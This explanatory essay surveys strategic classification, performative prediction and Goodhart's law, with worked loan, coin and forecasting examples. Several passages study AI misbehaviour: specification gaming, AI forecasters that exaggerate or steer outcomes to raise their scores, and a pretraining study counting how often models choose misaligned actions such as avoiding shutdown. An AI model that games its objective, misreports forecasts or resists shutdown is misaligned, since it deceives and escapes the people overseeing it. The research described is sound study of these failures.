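# Gaming, performative prediction and Goodhart's law: what they share with AI alignment

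## What happens when people know how a model will score them?

Organisations often have to base decisions on something other than what they care about. A bank wants borrowers who will repay, but it cannot know in advance who will, so it looks at credit scores. The goal is what the organisation wants, and the measure, or proxy, is the observable quantity that stands in for it.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing in 1975 about monetary policy in the United Kingdom. Relations between the money supply and the rest of the economy had looked stable, but he doubted they would stay stable once the authorities used them to set policy. Gamba and Hennesy quote him in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* as writing that a statistical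 regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular version ("when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure") is broader but less accurate, because it drops the "tend to" and some measures remain good after becoming targets. AI alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to do what their designers want, describe a similar failure called specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

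### Strategic classification

Researchers have a fairly exact theory of how people game a model. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as "accept" and "reject", and ordinary machine learning assumes that the people it classifies after deployment resemble those in its training data. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) drops that assumption. Its opening example is school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a child does at school, but books are cheap, and parents who know that the number counts can buy many that no one reads.

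Their model is a game with two players. The institution, which they call Jury, publishes a classifier $f$. The people it classifies, whom they call Contestant, see $f$ and may then change their features from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, which both sides know. Each person picks the best available position:

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \, [f(y) - c(x,y)]$$

In strategic classification, acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person gains 2 by being accepted and moves only if reaching some accepted position would reduce their payoff by less than that. Jury's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly after they have moved, with the correct answer determined by their original features.

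Game theorists call such a game a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. Committing first gives the institution an advantage because it can work out how people would respond to each rule it might publish, then choose the rule that does best after they respond. But the institution doesn't always lead. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) point out that a platform that updates much faster than its users adapt ends up as the follower. Ride-sharing drivers, for instance, have agreed to log off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

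How well Jury can do depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are separable, meaning that they have the form $c(x,y) = \max\{0,\, c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$, where $x$ is a person's starting point and $y$ is where they end up. The cost of buying books is separable, since going from 50 to 100 costs whatever 50 books cost. With separable costs, where a person can end up depends on a single number, $c_1(x)$. Whatever rule Jury publishes, the people it accepts are those whose $c_1(x)$ exceeds some threshold, so Jury only has to find a good threshold. For costs in general, getting within a small margin of the best rule is NP-hard, even if the cost behaves like an ordinary distance, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

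### A loan example, and who pays for robustness

In an invented example with separable costs, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, each faked credit point costs 0.02, and the bank wants applicants whose true score is at least 600. An applicant will fake up to 50 points, assuming that someone who only breaks even goes ahead. With a cutoff of 600, everyone with a true score of at least 550 gets a loan. With a cutoff of 650, only those with a true score of at least 600 do. The bank then makes no mistakes, even though the score is less informative because everyone with a true score between 600 and 650 now shows up at exactly 650.

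The bank does not pay for this. An honest applicant at 620 could once walk in, and now she must fake 30 points, at a cost of 0.60, to get a loan she always qualified for. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a classifier as the average, over qualified people, of the least each would have to spend to get in. If the qualified applicants in the example have true scores spread evenly from 600 to 700, the options look like this:

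| Cutoff | True scores that get in | Unqualified people admitted | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 and above | 550 to 600 | 0 |
| 625 | 575 and above | 575 to 600 | 0.06 |
| 650 | 600 and above | none | 0.25 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds whenever more creditworthy positions are always harder to reach. Under that condition, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the naive cutoff also imposes a higher burden. They argue that earlier work had looked only at the two extremes, and that an institution that counted the burden would often choose something in between. For example, the rule in the middle row halves the range of unqualified people who get in, with a quarter of the full burden.

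The burden is also uneven across groups. Suppose that for one group each faked point costs 0.04. At a cutoff of 650, its burden is 0.50, and its qualified members with scores between 600 and 625 give up because faking the missing points costs more than the loan is worth. Milli and colleagues proved that the gap between groups widens as the cutoff rises if one group faces higher costs or if its qualified members start from lower scores. They found the second condition in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They assumed a cost per point and did not observe anyone gaming, so the case study supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

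Lenders sometimes have a better response to gaming than raising the bar. Gamba and Hennesy model borrowers who can either inflate a figure by a fixed amount or leave it alone. If the true figure predicts repayment strongly enough, the lender does best by giving the reported figure *more* weight than the historical data justify. This leads every borrower to inflate, so the lender can subtract the same amount from everyone and predict as well as if nobody could cheat. The method works only if everyone inflates equally, and borrowers still bear the cost of inflating. But it suggests that gaming harms predictions mostly because people game by different amounts.

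### Gaming and improvement

The faking described so far did not make anyone more likely to repay. In practice, an applicant might open extra credit cards to raise her score, but she might also pay down her debts and become a safer borrower. Gaming raises only the measure, while improvement also advances the goal. A bank that treats paying down debt as cheating will require a higher score than it needs to.

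Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn the distinction into a definition. Let $Y$ be the quality the institution cares about. The improvement that a classifier $f$ brings about is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

If this is positive, $f$ encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Their example is a software company that favours applicants with many open-source contributions. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may simply like to contribute, in which case contributing more won't improve anyone's skill. Either explanation can produce the same correlation in the company's hiring records, and that correlation is enough to predict skill among people who don't know the rule. To choose an incentive, the company also needs to know whether contributing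 improves skill.

Miller and colleagues proved that designing a classifier that induces people to improve is at least as hard as causal discovery. They give an efficient procedure that can use any method for designing such classifiers, applied repeatedly, to recover the causal structure among the variables. Anyone who has succeeded at designing one must therefore have had causal knowledge.

A classifier can encourage improvement even if it uses features that don't cause the outcome. A mark on a hiring exam doesn't cause skill, but candidates will study if studying is an easier way to a high mark than cheating. The designer therefore needs to know how hard each way of raising a score is for the people being scored, as well as which features cause the outcome. Research continues on classifiers that reward improvement and penalise gaming at the same time, and is the subject of the last part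 of Naggita's doctoral thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026).

### Does secrecy help?

Lenders often hide their scoring rules to keep people from gaming them. Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. In Germany, volunteers gathered people's data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit-scoring algorithm. It is realistic to assume that people have a rough idea of the rule and act on it.

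Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They define the price of opacity as the classifier's error when people respond to their guess about it, minus its error when they respond to the actual classifier. If it is positive, the institution would do better to publish the classifier. They show that a small error in the guess can lead to a much larger error in the classifier's decisions. Suppose the bank in the earlier example keeps its cutoff of 650 secret, and applicants infer from friends' experiences that it is 645. Their guess is wrong only about scores between 645 and 650. But an applicant whose true score is 610 fakes just enough points to reach 645 and is rejected, as are all the other qualified applicants with true scores between 600 and 650.

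Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in general, people who respond differently to a guessed rule than they would to the real one are rejected when they would have been accepted under transparency. In experiments on loan data, people with few social connections to learn from fared worst.

The price of opacity can also be negative. Suppose the bank had naively set its secret cutoff at 600 and applicants guessed 595. The fakers would all stop at 595 and fail, the qualified applicants would pass without faking anything, and the bank would make no mistakes. If applicants guessed 605 instead, the bank would accept unqualified people with real scores as low as 555. So whether secrecy helps the bank depends on whether people guess too low or too high, and keeping the rule secret makes that hard for the bank to find out.

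*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) also finds that secrecy can backfire badly, in this case where applicants arrive one after another and the institution keeps adjusting its classifier. When the current classifier is hidden, applicants respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as students look up last year's admission cutoffs. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the weight on older classifiers declines. Compared with publishing the classifier, hiding it can multiply the institution's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, or by the number of different starting points from which people can arrive at the same appearance. These are worst-case results for deterministic learning methods, in a setting where some classifier would make no mistakes, so they do not show how often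 secrecy backfires.

The one good field test supports the opposite conclusion. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi to install an app on the smartphones of 1,557 Kenyans. The app imitated the lending apps common in Kenya, which calculate credit scores from phone use. Regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them.

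The experiment first measured how hard it was to game each behaviour. In some weeks the app offered each participant money for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as a few shillings per text message, and the researchers recorded how much the behaviour changed. Sending texts was easier to manipulate than making calls, and outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. The researchers used these measurements to build "strategy-robust" rules, which put less weight on behaviour that is easy to fake.

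In the final stage of the experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), an app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a particular trait, such as a high income. According to the online appendix, participants were randomly assigned a standard or a robust rule, and whether they were shown the rule was also random. Those who were shown it saw in plain language how many shillings they would lose for every ten texts and gain for every ten calls, and had sliders to try out different behaviour.

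*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that the standard rules lost 23% of their performance when they were disclosed (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The robust rules, which are designed to account for manipulation, lost 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points), so they avoided 59% of the loss. The 2020 version of the paper reported a loss of about 8% for the robust rules.

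Secrecy helped here even for rules built to withstand gaming. This contradicts the theory less than it seems to, because Ghalme and colleagues assume that people have learned a good approximation of the rule, whereas the Kenyan participants in the secret condition knew little beyond what the app was trying to guess. The researchers also made sure that nobody who had seen a formula later faced a secret rule for the same characteristic, so the experiment measured secrecy before any leak, when it should work best. Some of the rules were also weak to begin with, as phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

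### When AI developers are the ones taking the test

Companies that build AI models are in the same position as the loan applicant, because their scores on public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) influence sales and investment. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator and a developer as players in a Stackelberg game (one player moves first and the other responds). The evaluator wants models that are good at everything society needs but knows only some of the relevant tasks, and the developer may know of others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. The paper proves that no fixed list that omits relevant tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society.

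The proposed remedy is a private test with tasks drawn at random. A developer who can't tell which tasks will appear does best to train for all those that might. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, provided the developer knows about them and believes they could appear. The proven upper limit on society's loss grows with the gap between what the developer expects to be tested and what matters to society.

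Secrecy looks better here than in the bank example because Truong and colleagues assume that training for a task really makes the model better at it. The worry is that the model will improve at too few tasks, and uncertainty spreads the effort across more of them. Applicants who can only fake don't benefit in this way, because uncertainty just leads them to fake the wrong amount.

The protection weakens as the test is repeated, because each round shows the developer some of the tasks and teaches it more about the evaluator's habits. If every round reveals $k$ tasks out of a universe of $N$, the bound on society's loss after $t$ rounds is proportional to $kt/(kt+N)$. With 400 tasks and 4 revealed each round, the bound reaches half its ceiling after 100 rounds; with 32 revealed, it takes about 13. Revealing fewer tasks slows the developer's learning but makes the scores noisier, so models are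 harder to compare.

In their analysis, the evaluator restores the incentive by continually finding what its tests miss and adding it. They simulated this with tasks derived from MMLU-Pro, a broad question-answering benchmark, where the evaluator initially saw only four of eight underlying skills. Without correction, the gap between what the developer trained for and what society needed kept growing over 200 rounds. With correction, the gap grew at first and then shrank, and faster correction kept it smaller. Publishing everything and updating rarely was the worst combination, and they note that many benchmarks operate this way by default. Updates are slow in practice. HELM, a well-known public leaderboard, added about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

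## What happens when a prediction changes the thing it predicts?

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts even when nobody is trying to game the model. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A navigation app that forecasts an empty road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. Researchers call such predictions performative because deploying the model changes the data that people later use to judge it.

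Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what it forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a pollster forecasts that a candidate will get a share $\hat{y}$ of the vote, and the candidate then gets $R(\hat{y})$. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must meet the line $y = \hat{y}$ between 0 and 1, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication. This argument covers only a single number, but a machine learning model makes a different prediction for each person.

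### The distribution map

Ordinary supervised learning chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on data from a fixed distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying $\theta$. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces:

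$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Strategic classification is the special case of performative prediction in which the data change because each person changes their own features in whatever way serves them best. The optimal model is then the rule an institution would publish if it correctly anticipated how everyone would respond.

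The earlier loan example shows how the stable and optimal models can differ. Applicants can fake up to 50 points, and the bank wants true scores of at least 600. Suppose each true score is equally common. The bank starts with a cutoff of 600 and later learns who was qualified. It finds many applicants at exactly 600, almost all of them unqualified, so it raises the cutoff to 601, and applicants then fake enough points to reach 601. The bank keeps raising the cutoff one point at a time until it reaches 625. The applicants at exactly 625 have true scores from 575 to 625, and just over half are qualified, so rejecting them all would cause more mistakes than it prevented. The bank therefore stops at 625, which is stable. The optimal cutoff is 650, where the bank would make no mistakes, but it can't tell from its data at 625 how applicants would respond to 650.

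### A forecast that gains from exaggeration

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a biased coin, an example that involves no gaming. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1. The model's predicted probability of heads is $\frac{1}{2} + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\frac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the base signal and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback from prediction to outcome. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

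With $\mu = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a coin with $X = +1$, fitting a model to data from before any deployment gives $\theta = 0.2$, a prediction of 70%. Once deployed, that prediction raises the true chance to 72%. Repeated retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.22, then 0.222, and it settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.2222$. The optimal $\theta$ is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.25$.

| Model | Prediction | True chance | Loss from the coin's randomness | Loss from misprediction | Total |
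|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 70% | 72% | 0.2016 | 0.0004 | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 | 0 | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 75% | 72.5% | 0.1994 | 0.0006 | 0.2000 |

The stable model is exactly right. The optimal model overstates the chance by 2.5 percentage points but has a lower loss, because its prediction pushes the coin further from fair, and a fair coin is the hardest to predict. This reduces the loss slightly more than the overstatement increases it. If the feedback were equally strong in the opposite direction, the optimal model would understate the chance, predicting 66.7% when the true chance was 68.3%, because a higher prediction would push the coin back towards fair.

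Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a simple identity to separate the two ways of getting a low loss. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use, and write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ for the loss of $\theta$ on the data that $\phi$ produces. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

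Learning lowers the first term by fitting current data better, and steering lowers the second by changing the world that supplies the data. If the stable coin model is in use, the optimal model has a learning term of 0.2014 and a steering term of −0.0014. A developer who tested the optimal model on current data would reject it, because the stable model does better on the same data, at 0.2006. Anyone can check whether a model is stable by collecting data and refitting, but they generally can't tell from current data whether it is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

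### When does retraining settle down?

Companies usually respond to shifting data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move, in earth mover's distance, when the parameters change by one unit. This distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum, and the smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

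Suppose two candidate models are a distance $d$ apart. The data they produce are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. When a loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, a change in slope of that size moves its minimum by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is less than 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together, and they converge on a single point. In the coin example, each round cuts the remaining distance by a factor of ten.

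If nothing limits how abruptly the data respond to the model, retraining may have nothing to converge to. Suppose the model predicts a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever $\theta$ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. The optimal prediction is ½, which is always off by ½. Retraining can also fail when the data respond smoothly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss has no curvature and retraining jumps between 1 and −1, however weak the feedback.

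The researchers tested the theorem on 18,357 real credit records, 45% of which belonged to people who had defaulted. The simulated applicants could manipulate three of the ten features: their use of existing credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. A larger $\varepsilon$ made manipulation easier, but manipulating a feature never changed whether anyone repaid. Retraining converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and failed to converge when it was large. Only $\varepsilon = 0.01$ met the theorem's condition. A slower method, which takes one small step towards a better fit in each round, never met the condition for its own guarantee but still converged when $\varepsilon$ was small. So the conditions were stricter than necessary, at least in this simulation. Because the researchers invented the applicants' behaviour, the result is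 weak evidence of how real borrowers would respond.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved, but the bound on the distance can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. The model's parameter is $\theta$, the outcome is $z = \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $-\beta\theta z + \frac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. With $\gamma = \beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so it shrinks towards 0. But the performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. The paper's alternative is to experiment with different models, estimate how the data respond, and use that estimate to choose a model.

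### How much can a platform steer?

A small firm's predictions may barely affect anyone, and it then gains little by trying to steer. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its participants' data:

$$P = \sup_{a}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_i,\, z_i^{a}\big)$$

Here $a$ ranges over the actions open to the firm, $n$ is the number of participants, $z_i$ is participant $i$'s current data, $z_i^{a}$ is what those data would be if the firm took action $a$, and $d$ measures the distance between the two. They proved that power limits how much a firm can gain by steering rather than only learning. In their model of competition, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms offering interchangeable services have none.

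In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this kind of power in online search. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged Google and Bing results before the user saw them. It swapped results or hid advertisements and shopping boxes, but never added anything. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625. They dropped each person's first four days, when people were most likely to be thinking about the experiment.

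On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches that normally show a shopping box, a top result that moved down one place and also appeared alongside boxes and advertisements lost 66% of its clicks. Those searches made up only 3.2% of the data, so the 66% figure is much less certain than the basic effect of position.

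Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so each ranking was close to performatively stable. If a search engine learned only from clicks, its data could therefore support almost any ordering of the top few results. The result itself also mattered, because the one Google had ranked first got more clicks in first place than the others did there.

The experiment is relevant to the European Commission's case against Google, which the Commission fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of a rival's traffic. They assume that 80% of the rival's search referrals come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the rival is in the top two results, and that the average loss is four fifths of the 66%. The 80% and 70% are suppositions, so the estimate mainly illustrates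 how a regulator could do the calculation. The experiment measured how far a platform can move clicks. It did not test whether any platform does so to make its users more predictable.

### Forecasters paid for accuracy

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building "oracles", AI systems that answer questions but don't act in the world. A natural way to train one is with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its true beliefs. The squared loss in the coin example works this way. But the guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

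In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that can influence the outcomes they predict. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. They prove that for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. More exactly, if the world's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that the best forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome.

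Slightly exaggerating an honest forecast barely lowers its score, because the score is flat around the truth. If the exaggeration also makes the outcome slightly more predictable, the score rises in proportion to the size of the exaggeration but falls only in proportion to its square. So a forecaster can nearly always improve the score by exaggerating or understating a little.

The theorem alone doesn't show that the errors are large. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. That is about the error of a forecast that puts one probability 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. The simulations were simplified, and forecasts in them often had a lot of influence.

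When a question has two outcomes and forecasts have limited influence, some scoring rule can, in theory, make the error as small as one likes. But any such rule rewards accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

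An honest forecast can do harm. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published, because readers would react to them. Even a scoring rule that ensures near-honesty rewards some of these forecasts more than others, so the forecaster might score best by publishing one that causes a run.

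Oesterheld and colleagues therefore turn to stability. If training holds the outcome fixed while improving the forecast, then repeats this with new outcomes, it rewards only learning. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, every stable forecast is honest. The bank that reached a cutoff of 625 by retraining ended up with a worse cutoff than it could have had, but someone relying on an AI forecaster may prefer the stable forecast to the one with the best score. Which honest forecast training reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point, so it could still be the 90% one.

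Another approach is to ask what would happen under each available action and then choose one. This gives the forecaster a new incentive to misreport, because its forecasts affect the choice. Suppose a decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it reports honestly, the decision-maker picks A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely reports 20% for A and is honest about B, the decision-maker picks B and the expected score rises to −0.56.

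*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes using two or more forecasters and paying each its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action then raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. If action A has a 50% chance of success and one forecaster reports 20%, another can report 50%, get A chosen, and earn the higher score. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts about it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum payment can achieve this.

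The main theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments relaxed this assumption somewhat by making two different forecasts from the same model, in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Zero-sum training improved accuracy across all actions, while ordinary training produced forecasts that steered the choice and left the decision-maker worse off. The method also depends on describing the actions in enough detail. If they specify only which restaurant to visit, a forecast can still influence what someone orders there. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a very large set of detailed actions efficiently, but the decision-maker must still be able to list them.

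### Self-fulfilling text about AI

Language models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about AI going wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such writing makes models more likely to behave as it describes. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown, and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

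| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added text made up about 1% of the training data. For each main question, other AI models had written thousands of documents about similar situations, so the drop from 45% to 9% could partly reflect models learning the answers. But the held-out questions had no such documents, and the drop there was similarly large. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, since adding them made no difference on the held-out questions. Guessing would score 50%, so the 45% baseline may mean the model had no clear tendency either way.

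The benefit survived further training to make the models helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, which we wouldn't expect if the text were simply self-fulfilling. These models are small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting on a real task.

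As in performative prediction, a description of behaviour helps to cause the behaviour it describes. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, deploying a predictor changes the world that supplies its data, whereas here predictions in the training text help to shape the AI model they are about. Nobody scored the documents for accuracy or chose them to minimise a loss, so the experiment involved no steering in the formal sense.

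The closer comparison is with the pollster's public forecast, where $R$ gives the outcome that each forecast causes. Tice and colleagues in effect measured the response to a few different bodies of text. To complete the loop, people would have to write about how the resulting models behaved, and developers would have to train new models on that writing. Tice and colleagues didn't do this, so we don't know whether the process would stabilize or whether the models would end up behaving well.

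## In what ways does a measure fail once it is optimised?

Gaming and performative prediction both require the world to respond to a model, but a measure can also stop tracking its goal when nothing responds to it. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that "Goodhart's law" covers at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant presented simple models of these mechanisms and divided all but the regressional one into subtypes. They call whoever uses the measure the regulator. Below, $G$ is the regulator's goal and $M$ is the measure.

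### Choosing the highest scores

Regressional failure happens whenever a measure contains noise, so that $M = G + \text{noise}$. Anyone who picks a high $M$ is picking partly for a high goal and partly for lucky noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

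When both variances are 1, an option that measures 4 has an expected goal of 2, and one that measures 3 has an expected goal of 1.5. Selecting the higher measure therefore still helps, but only half as much as it seems to. If an employer hires the top scorer out of 1,000 applicants, that person will on average score about 4.6 and have a true ability of about 2.3. An employer who could see ability directly would hire someone with an average ability of about 3.2.

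Garrabrant considers this the most benign variant and the hardest to avoid. The regulator should still take the highest score, but should expect the result to fall short of it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to his post, objects that this isn't Goodhart's law. A randomly chosen seven-footer is probably worse at basketball than the best player, who may be much shorter, but height predicts skill among tall people about as well as it does among people in general. The objection seems right for normal noise, where the same formula holds at every score, but it is wrong for some other kinds of noise.

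In extremal failure, the highest values of the measure occur in unusual circumstances, where its relationship to the goal is different. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen:

- **Model insufficiency.** The regulator has learned a simplified relationship whose error is small in the range observed so far and large outside it. A farmer who has tried only small doses of fertiliser might fit a straight line to the yields, and the line would then recommend a dose that kills the crop.
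- **Change of regime.** The relationship itself changes at some point, so that $G = M + x$ when $M \le a$ and $G = M + y$ when $M > a$. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, and the same reading then goes with more damage.

A measure can look very good before this happens. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt:

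| Answer | How often it occurs | True acceptability | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88. If a developer draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84. With 100 draws, the bad answer is usually among them and has the highest score, so average acceptability falls to 0.47.

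### Changing the score

Causal failure requires the regulator to intervene, not just choose. Garrabrant's example is someone who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. Going to a basketball team to find tall people would have worked. Manheim and Garrabrant list three kinds of intervention that can break the link:

| Intervention | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|
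| Shared cause | $X$ causes both $G$ and $M$, and the regulator sets $X$ | A teacher drills general test-taking skills, after which one test says less about how students will do on another |
| Intermediary | $G$ causes $X$, which causes $M$, and the regulator sets $X$ | A doctor brings down a fever, and the thermometer no longer shows whether the infection has gone |
| Metric manipulation | The regulator sets $M$ directly | A teacher changes the grades |

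The remedy is to find out what causes what before intervening. Miller and colleagues showed that a designer needs the same knowledge to reward improvement.

Adversarial failure involves another agent with different goals. One subtype is named after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the agent knows the regulator's measure and selects first. The regulator uses $M_R = G_R + X$, where $X$ is error, and the agent selects for $M_A = G_A \cdot X$. Suppose a university hires researchers by counting publications, and a head of department who wants to hire friends puts forward only those friends who publish a lot of trivial papers. The university then hires the friends under its own rule, even though the head hasn't changed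 anyone's publication count.

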